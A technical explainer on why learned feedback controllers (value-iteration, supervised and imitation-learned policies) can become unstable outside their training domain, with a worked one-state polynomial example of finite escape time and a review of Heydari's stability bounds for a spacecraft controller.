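# Learned Controllers Outside Their Training Domain: Disturbances, Invalid Approximations and Closed-Loop Instability

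## Feedback control, disturbances and the training domain

A feedback controller, or policy, is a function that takes the current state of a system and returns a control input. For a hovering drone, the state is a list of positions, angles and velocities, and the input is a set of motor thrusts. Engineers can derive this function from a model of the system, or they can learn it by fitting an adjustable function to data or optimization results. The training domain of a learned controller is the bounded set of states used to fit it.

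Suppose an engineer fits a drone's hover controller on a box of states within one meter of the target point in each direction and with at most one meter per second in each velocity. A gust then raises the drone's sideways speed to two meters per second. The controller is a formula, so it still returns thrusts, but nobody has compared its thrusts at such a speed with the right ones. They may slow the drone down, or they may push it the wrong way, in which case the next state lies farther outside the box.

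Heydari (2014) describes a similar case in *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors*, a controller fitted to move a spacecraft into a circular orbit. The state has four scaled numbers, two for position and two for velocity relative to the target orbit. Heydari trained the controller on 500 random states with every coordinate between −0.3 and 0.3, and calls such a controller invalid once the state leaves the training domain.

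A learned controller does not necessarily fail as soon as it meets conditions outside its training domain. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) describes a policy that trained in simulated winds of up to 12 meters per second and then flew in simulated winds of 13 to 15. Its error stayed bounded, at worst 3.8 meters root-mean-square, while a simpler controller with no wind information broke down. The training limit in this case was on wind speed, however, rather than on the state itself.

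### The closed loop

In discrete time, with k counting the steps, the system obeys

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ

where xₖ is the state, uₖ the input, f the modeled dynamics and wₖ an additive disturbance such as wind. Errors in the model can go into the same term, as they do in the tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. In continuous time the rate of change takes the place of the next state: dx/dt = f(x, u) + w(t). Setting u = π(x), where π is the controller, gives the closed loop, in which each state determines the input that helps to produce the next state.

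A transient disturbance, such as a gust, ends, while a persistent one, such as a steady wind, continues. Once a gust has passed, w is zero again, and the gust's only remaining effect is the state in which it left the system. Whether the system survives the gust therefore depends on whether the undisturbed closed loop returns to its target when started from that state.

### Stability and invariant sets

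An equilibrium is a state where the undisturbed closed loop remains if it starts there. By convention, the target is an equilibrium at x = 0. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to it.

A Lyapunov function L makes it possible to prove convergence without computing trajectories. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along trajectories, much as friction reduces the energy of a pendulum. A sublevel set of L contains the states where L(x) ≤ c for some chosen c. If L decreases throughout a closed and bounded sublevel set, a trajectory that starts there still has L ≤ c after every step, so it never leaves the set. The set is then forward-invariant, and it lies inside the region of attraction.

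A box of training states usually lacks this property. In Heydari's discretization, one step lasts 0.01 time units, and thrust during that step changes only the velocities. A spacecraft at position 0.3 moving outward at 0.3 will therefore be at 0.303, outside the box, one step later, even without a disturbance and whatever the controller does.

Trajectories that start in the set must stay in it for every allowed disturbance w, and engineers then call the set robustly invariant. A persistent disturbance generally keeps the state from settling at the target, so the relevant guarantee is input-to-state stability, which bounds the remaining distance to the target in terms of the size of the disturbance.

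### Cost, value function and the Bellman equation

Optimal control picks π by minimizing a cost. Over an infinite horizon the cost from a starting state x₀ is

J(x₀, π) = U(x₀, u₀) + U(x₁, u₁) + U(x₂, u₂) + …

with U(x, u) = Q(x) + uᵀRu. The term Q(x) penalizes distance from the target, and the term with the positive definite matrix R penalizes effort. In the spacecraft problem a squared unit of state error costs a hundred times as much as a squared unit of thrust. The value function of a policy is its total future cost from each state. The optimal value function V(x) is the smallest cost that any policy achieves from x, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

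V(x) = min over u of { U(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) }

The first step has cost U(x, u) and leads to the state f(x, u), from which the minimum remaining cost is V(f(x, u)). At state x, the optimal controller applies the input that minimizes the sum of these two costs. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a one-step example that can be solved by hand. The system is x₁ = x₀ + u₀ and the cost is ½ru₀² + ½sx₁², where r and s are positive weights. Setting the derivative of ½ru² + ½s(x + u)² with respect to u to zero yields u = −sx/(r + s). This is a feedback law because it gives the best input for every x.

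In continuous time the counterpart is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, a partial differential equation for V. For dynamics f(x) + g(x)u and a running cost ℓ(x) + β‖u‖², the optimal input is

u(x) = −(1/2β) g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

as Gómez-Aedo, Azmi and colleagues (2026) write in *Hessian-augmented Supervised Learning for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*. The controller thus depends on the slope of V and not on its height.

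An exact solution of the Bellman equation would make the undisturbed closed loop stable. Rearranging the equation at the optimal input gives V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) = −U(x, π(x)), which is negative everywhere except at the target, so V is a Lyapunov function for that loop. *Global Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Jiang and Jiang, 2014) uses the same fact in continuous time. But the equation does not include the disturbance w. An optimal controller copes with a gust only by reading the state that the gust produces, and this works if V is right at that state, which is always true of the exact V but depends on the state for a fitted one.

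Engineers use a fitted approximation because they cannot compute the exact solution for most systems. The direct method stores V on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of states. With 51 points per coordinate, Lee counts 2,601 values for two states, 6,765,201 for four, and 17,596,287,801 for six. A quadrotor model with twelve states would need about 3 × 10²⁰ values at the same spacing. Gómez-Aedo and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about five states.

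This is the curse of dimensionality, and it remains a problem. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), which computes related value functions for tasks such as reaching a goal or avoiding an obstacle, lists it as a limitation and points to deep learning as a way to reduce it. Some systems have enough structure to avoid this problem. For a linear system with quadratic cost, V is quadratic, and finding it reduces to solving a matrix equation, which gives the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Gómez-Aedo and colleagues also cite power-series methods that handle more than a thousand states when the dynamics are polynomial.

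### Ways of learning a controller

Approximate value iteration starts from a guess for V and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly, fitting a new function after each pass. Writing V̂ᵢ for the fit after i passes and εᵢ for the approximation error of the new fit,

V̂ᵢ₊₁(x) = min over u of { U(x, u) + V̂ᵢ(f(x, u)) } + εᵢ(x)

for every x in the training domain. Heydari began with V̂₀ = 0, evaluated the minimum at the 500 sampled states, and fitted a polynomial with quadratic and cubic terms by least squares. The process converged after 330 passes. A second fit, the actor, then mapped states directly to inputs, so that the spacecraft would not have to solve a minimization at every step.

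This method trains on states from all over the box, including corners that a well-controlled spacecraft might never visit. It can also use values from slightly outside the box, because the minimum at x depends on V̂ᵢ at the next state f(x, u), which may lie outside when x is near the boundary. The fit is then based partly on unchecked extrapolated values, and errors carry over from each pass to the next.

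Supervised fitting avoids the repeated passes. An engineer picks many starting states and solves a separate optimal control problem from each. Each solution is open-loop, which *Offline Supervised Learning V.S. Online Direct Policy Optimization* (2022) defines as a control for one fixed starting state that takes only time as its input. Such a control cannot correct for a gust that pushes a drone off the planned path. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) describes the remedy, which is to fit a single function of the state to all the solutions.

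The training data depend on which states the engineer keeps from each optimal trajectory. Gómez-Aedo and colleagues spread their starting states almost evenly over a box and record V and its derivatives at those states. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) instead pools the states along each whole trajectory, and *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022) also describes collecting whole trajectories. Pooling yields far more data per solution, but the samples lie along the optimal routes to the target. A sideways push can move the system between those routes, to a state that is inside the box but has few samples near it.

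Imitation learning replaces the computed optimum with an expert, either a person or a controller too slow to run in real time. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the learner fits the expert's inputs at the states the expert visited. A good expert seldom enters poor states, so the data may contain few examples of recovering from them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls the error at the expert's own states on-expert error, and lists injecting noise during the demonstrations as one known way to cover more states.

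The coverage of the training data matters even when the system is stable. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), imitation errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even if the dynamics are stable both with and without the expert's feedback. The errors grow through the feedback loop between the dynamics and the learned controller. A small error in the control input shifts the state, and the controller is slightly less accurate at the shifted state. Expert data with good coverage prevents this growth, even when the dynamics are unstable.

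Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The learner tries inputs, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy according to a reward, so its training data come from the states that its own trials reach. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, the learner swings up and balances a pole on a cart, and an episode ends as soon as the cart leaves a fixed interval, so the policy gets no practice at returning from outside it. In offline reinforcement learning, the data come from a fixed record, and the finished policy may reach states that the record barely covers. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in closed-loop guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning. The hardware-oriented paper *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (2026) trains a quadrotor controller on disturbance parameters from a fixed distribution. It does not consider values outside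 that distribution or formal stability guarantees.

### What universal approximation covers

People sometimes defend learned controllers on the grounds that neural networks are universal approximators. Let K be a compact (closed and bounded) set of states. A family of continuous functions is a universal approximator on K if, for every continuous target g and every ε > 0, some h in the family satisfies |h(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every x in K. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard result that polynomials of unlimited degree qualify, by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It also gives the result that networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width qualify, provided that the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies) is continuous and not a polynomial.

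The guarantee is strong within K because it bounds the error at every point, not just on average. However, it only establishes that a suitable network exists, without giving its size or a training method that finds the right weights. Training commonly minimizes the average error over samples, which can be small even when errors are large where samples are few.

The target must also be continuous. Heydari proves that the targets in value iteration are continuous at every finite iteration if the initial guess and the function approximator are continuous. The minimizing input can still change discontinuously with the state, so the theorem may not cover a fit of the controller even where it covers a fit of V.

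The theorem does not bound the error outside K. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) points out that the usual versions allow errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input. Van Nuland also calls it a common misconception that networks can approximate every continuous function uniformly over the whole space; with ordinary activation functions they cannot do so even for sin x or eˣ. They can do so for functions that tend to zero far from the origin, but a value function typically grows with distance from the target. *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* (2024) extends the theory to unbounded domains by working in other function spaces, which changes what counts as a small error. Jiang and Jiang conclude that a control policy built on a neural approximation may not stabilize the system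 from every starting state.

A learned controller can therefore go wrong in two ways. The first is a bad approximation inside the training domain. Gómez-Aedo and colleagues show this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state nonlinear system, with training states from the square where both coordinates lie between −3 and 3. They fitted a polynomial with 61 coefficients to only 15 samples. Values of V alone supply 15 equations, and values with slopes supply 45. Both fits failed to stabilize the system from the two starting states shown, (2, −1) and (2, 1), which are well inside the square. Adding second derivatives raised the count to 90 equations, and the resulting controller stayed close to the optimal trajectory. Testing the first two fits on new states from the same square could have revealed the problem in advance.

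An approximation outside the domain is invalid in Heydari's sense, even if its outputs there are good, because no training sample or error bound covers those states. Testing inside the box cannot detect this kind of fault. Heydari checked the spacecraft fit at 20,000 further states, but they were all on a grid within the original box, so none were at position 0.303.

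## A one-state system worked through in numbers

A system with a single state is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand where a controller stops working and why. The example below is an illustration computed for this text, not a published experiment. The system is

dx/dt = x³ + u + w

where x is one number and the target is x = 0. Without control, the cubic term pushes x away from the target, weakly nearby (at a rate of 0.125 when x = 0.5) and strongly far away (at a rate of 8 when x = 2). The cost is the integral over time of x² + u².

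### The optimal controller

With no disturbance, the HJB equation for this system is

min over u of { V′(x)(x³ + u) + x² + u² } = 0

where V′ is the slope of the value function. The minimizing input is u = −V′/2, and putting it back into the equation leaves

x² + x³V′ − V′²/4 = 0

which is quadratic in V′, with solutions V′ = 2x³ ± 2x√(1 + x⁴). The cost must rise with distance from the target, so V′ must have the same sign as x, and only the plus sign gives that. The optimal controller is therefore

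u* = −x³ − x√(1 + x⁴)

and the closed loop is dx/dt = −x√(1 + x⁴).

Elias, Sun and Motee (2026), in *From Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman to Riccati via Carleman*, derive a formula for all one-state systems of this type, and it gives the same result here. Sontag's formula, in *Stability and Stabilization*, provides a second check without using a cost function. It builds a stabilizing controller from any function that a suitable input can always decrease. Applied to x²/2, it also gives u*.

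With one state, the sign of dx/dt determines stability. If dx/dt is negative at every positive x and positive at every negative x, the state always moves toward zero. The optimal closed loop meets this condition, so it converges to zero from every starting state.

### Two polynomials in place of learned controllers

Let the training domain be the interval from −1 to 1. For small x, the square root has the expansion

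√(1 + x⁴) = 1 + x⁴/2 − x⁸/8 + x¹²/16 − …

Cutting it off after two terms or after three gives two polynomial controllers:

A: u = −x³ − x − x⁵/2

B: u = −x³ − x − x⁵/2 + x⁹/8

Like a trained controller, these untrained polynomials are accurate on a bounded set, and nothing limits their error outside it. Engineers also use such polynomials in practice. Breiten, Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Numerical Study of Polynomial Feedback Laws for a Bilinear Control Problem*, build controllers from a Taylor expansion of the value function. Their guarantee covers only starting states close enough to the target, and how close depends on the polynomial's degree.

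Both errors are largest at the edge of the domain, x = 1, where the exact square root is 1.4142, A gives 1.5 and B gives 1.375. The largest error is therefore about 0.086 for A and 0.039 for B, which makes B more than twice as accurate by this measure.

B also has a slightly lower cost inside the domain. For any controller that brings the state to zero, the HJB equation implies that its cost exceeds the optimum by the integral of (u − u*)² over time. From x = 1, the optimal cost is about 1.648, which A exceeds by about 0.02 percent and B by about 0.003 percent. An engineer who looked only at the training domain would choose B.

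The closed loops are

A: dx/dt = −x − x⁵/2

B: dx/dt = −x − x⁵/2 + x⁹/8

Under A, both terms point toward zero at every x, so A stabilizes the system from every starting state. Under B, the last term points away from zero. It is tiny inside the domain (0.048 at x = 0.9), but it grows with the ninth power of x and reaches 8.59 at x = 1.6. The outward and inward terms balance when x⁸/8 = 1 + x⁴/2. With z = x⁴, this becomes z² − 4z − 8 = 0, whose positive solution is z = 2 + √12 ≈ 5.464, or |x| ≈ 1.529. The state returns to zero if |x| starts below this value and grows without bound if it starts above.

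B remains closer to u* than A after x leaves the training domain, until |x| reaches about 1.24. At x = 1.5 the error is 3.20 for B and 1.60 for A. The direction of the error also matters. A pushes toward the target harder than the optimal controller does, which wastes effort but is safe in this system. B pushes too weakly, which is risky because the cubic term in the dynamics drives x away from the target.

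### A brief kick and finite escape time

Suppose the state x is at 0.9, inside the training domain, when a disturbance hits. It ends before the controller can react, and its only effect is to shift x.

A kick of 0.6 moves the state to 1.5, well outside the domain but just inside B's region of attraction. The state re-enters the domain after about 0.34 time units under B, compared with 0.23 under the optimal controller. Someone who saw only this trial might conclude that B works well on states it was never fitted to.

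A kick of 0.7 moves the state to 1.6. The optimal controller brings it back into the domain in 0.25 time units, and A does so in 0.21. B applies an input of −2.35, where the optimal input is −8.49. B's input has the right sign but is too small to offset the cubic term of +4.10, so x keeps growing. Past x ≈ 1.675, B's input becomes positive and pushes the state further outward. The state reaches infinity about 0.055 time units after the kick.

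The state grows without limit within a finite time, beyond which the solution does not exist. Control theorists call this finite escape time. The standard example is dx/dt = x² with x = 1 at the start. Åström and Murray (2010), in the chapter *Dynamic Behavior* of their textbook *Feedback Systems*, give the solution x = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. They attribute this to the slope of x², which grows without bound as x grows. If a fixed constant bounded the slope of the right-hand side everywhere, a solution would exist for all time.

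For large x, B's closed loop behaves like dx/dt = x⁹/8. Under that equation, the state reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/x⁸, and each doubling of x takes 1/256 as long as the one before. In the run from 1.6, the state takes about 0.050 time units to reach 2 and only 0.005 more to reach infinity, so an alarm or backup controller triggered at x = 2 would have almost no time to act.

A linear system cannot escape to infinity in finite time, because even an unstable one grows only exponentially. A nonlinear system may escape from some starting states and not from others. In NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a set of course notes, the solution of dx/dt = x² that starts at 1/3 escapes at time 3, while the one that starts at −1/2 converges to zero. No physical quantity becomes infinite, and the notes interpret escape as a sign that the model stops being valid before that moment. In a real machine, a motor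 might have reached its limit or a part might have broken by then.

The escape is partly due to the plant. With the controller switched off, dx/dt = x³ also escapes to infinity starting from x = 1.6, after about 0.195 time units. Under B the escape takes less than a third as long, so from this state B is worse than no control.

### A constant disturbance

Now let the state start at rest at zero and let a constant disturbance w push it in the positive direction. Under B the closed loop is

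dx/dt = w − (x + x⁵/2 − x⁹/8)

The expression in brackets is the restoring rate, the speed at which the undisturbed loop would move the state back. It rises from zero to 1.375 at x = 1, peaks at about 1.848 near x = 1.27, and then falls to zero at x = 1.529.

If w is at most 1.375, the state cannot leave the training domain. At x = 1 the restoring rate is 1.375, so dx/dt is zero or negative there. By symmetry, a push in the other direction within the same bound cannot take the state past x = −1. This argument doesn't require w to be constant, so the training domain is robustly invariant under any disturbance of size at most 1.375. The proof uses only B's values at the two edges.

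For a constant disturbance w between 1.375 and about 1.848, the state leaves the domain but stays bounded. With w = 1.8, it settles near x = 1.20, where the restoring rate equals the disturbance. The restoring rate falls back to 1.8 at x ≈ 1.32, so a further kick of just over 0.12 would send the state to infinity. Without the constant disturbance, that would take a kick of about 1.53 from rest.

Above 1.848 the disturbance exceeds the restoring rate at every positive x, and the state escapes.

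The optimal controller has no such limit. Its restoring rate, x√(1 + x⁴), grows without bound, so it balances any constant disturbance w at some state. With w = 1.9, which is too large for B, the state settles near 1.15, and with w = 100 it settles at about 4.64. A also keeps the state bounded under any constant disturbance.

A system that converges from every starting state without a disturbance can still diverge under a bounded one. Slides for a lecture hosted by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) give the example dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the disturbance. When u = 0, the state converges to zero from any starting point. When u = 1, dx/dt = x² − x + 1, which is always at least 3/4, so the state grows to infinity.

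### More accurate fits with smaller stable regions

Adding more terms to B reduces the largest error on the domain but does not reliably enlarge the region of attraction. The next term gives controller C = B − x¹³/16, and the one after that gives D = C + 5x¹⁷/128. The largest error falls to 0.023 for C and 0.016 for D. C stabilizes every state, but D diverges once |x| exceeds about 1.31, so its region of attraction is smaller than B's. This pattern continues because the terms alternate in sign, and for large x the highest power dominates, so its sign determines whether the state returns. Among the controllers whose last term pushes the state outward, the boundary of the region of attraction approaches |x| = 1 as terms are added.

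Elias and colleagues explain that singularities in the complex plane determine where the series converges, even when the exact solution is smooth at every real x. Here √(1 + x⁴) is singular where x⁴ = −1, and all four of those points lie at distance 1 from zero. The series therefore diverges beyond |x| = 1, where the training domain ends. Elias and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of terms inside the range of convergence. Outside it, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

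*Local Solutions of the Dynamic Programming Equations and the Hamilton Jacobi Bellman* also warns that a higher degree does not guarantee a larger region of validity. It may still help in a particular case. Corbin and Kramer (2026), in *Nonlinear Feedback Control in High Dimensions using the Polynomial-Polynomial Regulator*, study the one-state system dx/dt = x/10 − 2x² + x³ + u. Their linear controller leaves an unstable equilibrium at about x = −0.42, and trajectories that start below it diverge. Their cubic controller stabilizes the system from every initial state.

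Corbin and Kramer found the reverse for an inverted pendulum. Of their controllers of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, only the linear one stabilized the pendulum from every state. Yet from a starting state where the ideal control effort is zero, the linear controller had a cost of 0.449, compared with 0.00016 for the controller of degree 9. They attribute the trade-off to the faster growth of high powers far from the target.

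A controller without high powers of x can also fail outside the domain. Fitting a straight line through zero to u* by least squares, with equal weight on every state in the domain, gives u ≈ −1.79x. The closed loop is then dx/dt = x³ − 1.79x, which diverges beyond |x| = √1.79 ≈ 1.34. The LQR controller, designed for the linearized system, is u = −x, and its closed loop diverges beyond |x| = 1, which happens to be the edge of the domain.

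Another simple design uses u* exactly inside the domain and holds the input at its edge value beyond each edge. For x above 1, the input stays at −(1 + √2) ≈ −2.414 while the cubic term keeps growing. The two cancel when x³ = 2.414, at x ≈ 1.34, and any state beyond that escapes.

The table lists all eight controllers in order of their largest error on the training domain. The last column gives the largest constant disturbance, applied from rest, under which the state stays bounded.

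| Controller | Largest error on the domain | Starting states that return to zero | Disturbance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | all | none |
| Optimal inside, constant outside | 0 | −1.34 to 1.34 | 1.41 |
| D | 0.016 | −1.31 to 1.31 | 1.68 |
| C | 0.023 | all | none |
| B | 0.039 | −1.53 to 1.53 | 1.85 |
| A | 0.086 | all | none |
| Least-squares line | 0.63 | −1.34 to 1.34 | 0.92 |
| LQR | 1.41 | −1 to 1 | 0.38 |

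The errors of these controllers on the training domain do not predict which will perform better outside it. The least-squares line's largest error on the domain is about forty times that of D, yet it recovers from slightly more distant states. But it tolerates a much smaller constant disturbance than D, so which of the two is more robust depends on the measure used.

The clearest case is the first two rows, where the controllers give identical inputs at every state in the domain and differ only in whether the input keeps growing when the plant requires it to. Elias and colleagues show the same problem in a biological model of glycolysis. The input is the activity of an enzyme, and the state is the level of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. As ATP falls toward zero, the activity needed to hold its level grows without bound. The optimal controller supplies that activity and recovers from any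 positive level, but the LQR controller's output stays bounded, so it cannot recover from low levels.

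## When approximation error still leaves a stable region

Controller B in the one-state example comes from a slightly wrong value function, yet it returns every state in its training domain to zero. This is possible because the exact value function decreases by the full running cost U(x, u) at every step along the optimal closed loop. An approximation can therefore decrease by less and still serve as a Lyapunov function on a suitable set.

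### An approximate value function as a Lyapunov function

In continuous time, an engineer can measure the remaining margin by putting the fitted function V̂ into the HJB equation. Take dynamics f(x) + g(x)u and running cost Q(x) + uᵀRu, and let û be the input that minimizes the expression in the equation when V̂ replaces V. The quantity

r(x) = Q(x) + ûᵀRû + ∇V̂(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)û)

is zero for the exact value function. For a fit it is usually not zero, and r is then the residual. The last term is the rate at which V̂ changes along the closed loop, so that rate equals −Q − ûᵀRû + r.

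Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, proves stability from a bound on this residual. Suppose V̂ is zero at the target and positive near it, and r(x) ≤ ρQ(x), with ρ below 1, throughout a sublevel set of V̂ inside the domain. Then V̂ falls at a rate of at least (1 − ρ)Q(x), and every trajectory that starts in the set converges to the target. Only a positive residual can break this bound on r(x). If the stronger bound |r(x)| ≤ ρQ(x) holds, then V̂ is also within a fraction ρ of the optimal value function V, and the controller's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction 2ρ/(1 − ρ).

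The one-state example gives a feel for these bounds. The value function behind each polynomial controller has slope V̂′ = −2u, and the algebra gives

A: r/Q = −x⁸/4

B: r/Q = x¹²/8 − x¹⁶/64

A's residual is never positive, so Liu's condition holds at every x, which agrees with the earlier finding that A stabilizes the system from every starting point. B's residual is at most 0.109Q on the training domain and stays below Q until |x| reaches about 1.22. B's true region of attraction extends to |x| = 1.53. The condition underestimates this region because it omits the effort term ûᵀRû, which also helps V̂ decrease. The cost bound is much looser. It allows B a cost 25 percent above the optimum, while the actual excess from x = 1 is about 0.003 percent.

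Similar results exist in discrete time. *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (2026) gives conditions under which two value functions for systems with limited inputs are control Lyapunov functions, meaning functions that a suitable input can always decrease.

### How errors build up in value iteration

In approximate value iteration, εᵢ is only the error that the new fit adds in one pass. The total distance from the exact result also includes the effect of earlier errors, and Heydari compares their possible growth to resonance. If every fit added the same small amount e at every state, V̂ would be 330e too high after 330 passes.

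Much of the theory avoids this by discounting, which multiplies future costs by a factor below 1 at each step, so old errors fade. With a factor of 0.99, repeated errors of size e add up to at most 100e. But Heydari (2014), in *Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors*, points out that such bounds go to infinity as the factor approaches 1, so they do not cover the undiscounted costs that are usual in control.

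Heydari's alternative is to limit the error in proportion to the cost of the state. The assumption is that

|εᵢ(x)| ≤ c U(x, 0), with 0 ≤ c < 1

at every x in the training domain and in every pass. Here U(x, 0) is the running cost at x when the controller applies no input, which is just Q(x). The permitted error therefore shrinks to zero at the target. Added up along a trajectory, the errors come to at most c times the trajectory's own cost, which is finite if the controller works.

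A uniform bound on the error does not guarantee that its integral along a trajectory is finite. Liu gives a counterexample in continuous time with the system dx/dt = −x and the state cost x². The error is zero at the target and can be made arbitrarily small elsewhere, but near the target it shrinks only as 1/|log|x||. Because the state approaches zero exponentially, the error along the trajectory decays like 1/t, and its integral is infinite.

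The proportional limit lets Heydari bound V̂ᵢ between the results of two exact value iterations. The iteration with running cost U(x, u) + cU(x, 0) gives the upper bound V̄ᵢ, and the one with running cost U(x, u) − cU(x, 0) gives the lower bound V̲ᵢ. All three iterations start from the same guess, which must lie between zero and (1 − c)U(x, 0), so V̂₀ = 0 is allowed.

The proof is by induction. If V̂ᵢ ≤ V̄ᵢ, then the minimum over u of U(x, u) + V̂ᵢ(f(x, u)) is no larger than the same minimum computed with V̄ᵢ. The fit then adds at most cU(x, 0), which the running cost for V̄ already includes, so V̂ᵢ₊₁ ≤ V̄ᵢ₊₁. The same reasoning gives the lower bound.

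The two exact iterations converge to the optimal value functions for their costs. Since these costs are between 1 − c and 1 + c times the original cost, V̂ᵢ(x) ends up between (1 − c)V(x) and (1 + c)V(x) after many passes. Its total error does not keep growing, and it goes to zero uniformly over the domain as c approaches zero.

The result has two limitations. V̂ᵢ may keep oscillating between the bounds instead of settling. The proof also does not separately cover next states just outside the training domain, where the limit on εᵢ does not apply.

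### From the value function to a stable controller

A bounded V̂ does not by itself give a stable controller. Heydari therefore adds a stopping rule: training ends once |V̂ᵢ₊₁(x) − V̂ᵢ(x)| ≤ δ(x) at every x in the domain, where δ is the tolerance. Let hᵢ(x) be the input that minimizes U(x, u) + V̂ᵢ(f(x, u)). Replacing V̂ᵢ₊₁ by V̂ᵢ + δ and rearranging gives

V̂ᵢ(f(x, hᵢ(x))) − V̂ᵢ(x) ≤ −U(x, hᵢ(x)) + cU(x, 0) + δ(x)

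The left-hand side is the change in V̂ᵢ over one step of the closed loop, and stability requires it to be negative.

In flight, the spacecraft uses the actor, whose input is hᵢ(x) + μ(x), where μ is the actor's own fitting error. Let L_U and L_V be the largest rates at which U(x, u) and V̂ᵢ(f(x, u)) change as u changes. The actor's error can then raise the right-hand side by at most (L_U + L_V)‖μ(x)‖. Because any input costs at least as much as none, V̂ᵢ is certain to fall if

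‖μ(x)‖ < ((1 − c)U(x, 0) − δ(x)) / (L_U + L_V)

at every state in the domain other than the target.

The numerator is the running cost U(x, 0) minus cU(x, 0), which bounds the errors in the fitted value function (the critic), and minus δ(x), which accounts for early stopping. The remainder limits the actor's error. If δ(x) is at least (1 − c)U(x, 0) at any state away from the target, no actor can meet the condition. An engineer can check for this before training the actor, and Heydari's remedy is a more flexible critic. The engineer can estimate every term from the trained functions because the condition does not include the optimal value function.

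The condition is hardest to meet close to the target. With a quadratic state cost, the limit on the actor's error shrinks with the square of the distance to the target. If the actor's linear coefficients are slightly off, its error shrinks only in proportion to the distance, so it breaks the condition at states close enough to the target, though it may still be stable. The condition is this strict because it uses single values of L_U and L_V for the whole domain, although both rates become small near the target. Values computed separately on small regions around the target would permit an error proportional to the distance.

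### Why the trajectory must stay in the training domain

The bounds on εᵢ, δ and μ hold only in the training domain. Outside it, the inequality for the change in V̂ᵢ is not guaranteed, so V̂ᵢ may rise. A trajectory can leave the domain while V̂ᵢ is still falling, so a decrease in V̂ᵢ at every state in the domain is not enough to guarantee stability.

Heydari closes this gap with a sublevel set. Let r̄ be the largest level for which the set of states with V̂ᵢ(x) ≤ r̄ lies in the training domain. V̂ᵢ decreases along trajectories in this set, so the set is forward-invariant. A trajectory that starts there stays in the training domain, where the inequality applies, and converges to the target. The set is thus an estimate of the region of attraction, though the true region may be larger.

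A disturbance breaks this argument, since the next state is then f(x, u) + w, and V̂ᵢ may be higher there than at x.

The spacecraft's polynomial critic has quadratic and cubic terms. Unless all the cubic coefficients are zero, it falls toward minus infinity in some direction, so its sublevel sets include states far outside the box. The guaranteed set must therefore be only the piece around the target, and an engineer must also check that no single step can jump from this piece to another. Continuous-time trajectories cannot jump, so Liu only requires that the part of the sublevel set inside the domain does not touch the domain's edge.

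### The spacecraft example

Heydari estimated c for the spacecraft controller by measuring the critic's error in all 330 passes and dividing it by U(x, 0). The largest ratio was about 0.10 on the 500 training states and 0.15 on the grid of 20,000 test states. The actor's error was at most 0.02, compared with inputs of up to about 10, and the error stayed below 22 percent of its limit at every test state.

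These checks support the stability condition without proving it. A grid of 20,000 points in four dimensions has only about twelve points per coordinate, spaced about 0.05 apart. The ratio could be higher between grid points, and the grid has almost no points very close to the target, where the condition is hardest to meet.

The tolerance also needs checking. Heydari used a constant tolerance of 0.01 to decide when to stop training. In this problem U(x, 0) is ‖x‖², so that tolerance exceeds (1 − c)U(x, 0) at every state within about 0.11 of the target. For the stability check, Heydari instead set δ(x) to the measured difference between the last two passes at each test state.

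In simulation, the controller reached the target orbit from the starting state (0.05, 0.15, 0.3, −0.3) at a cost of 4.1168. A separate numerical optimization from the same state gave 4.1161, so the controller was within 0.02 percent of the optimum. The critic's estimate was 4.1023, between the values of 3.6148 and 4.6094 that Heydari computed for the reduced and increased costs. No coordinate left the training interval during the run.

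The theorem did not guarantee this good behavior, because the critic's value at the starting state is 4.10 and the largest sublevel set inside the box has level r̄ = 1.05. If the critic were purely quadratic, a start in the same direction would have to be about half as far from the target to be in that set. The level is low because r̄ is the smallest value of the critic on the surface of the box. The starting state is on that surface, since both of its velocities are at their limits, but the critic's value at another point on the surface is only 1.05.

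To include the starting state, Heydari widened the training interval for every coordinate to [−0.5, 0.5] and raised the number of samples to 2,000. With the same polynomial terms, c rose to about 0.7 and the actor's error exceeded its limit by up to 20 percent. Heydari then added fourth- and fifth-degree terms to the critic and third- and fourth-degree terms to the actor, which lowered c to 0.26 and met the condition again.

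| Training interval | Coefficients in the critic | c | Largest actor error, as a share of its limit | Guaranteed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 30 | 0.15 | 22% | 1.05 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 30 | about 0.7 | 120% | none |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 121 | 0.26 | 0.24% | 4.16 |

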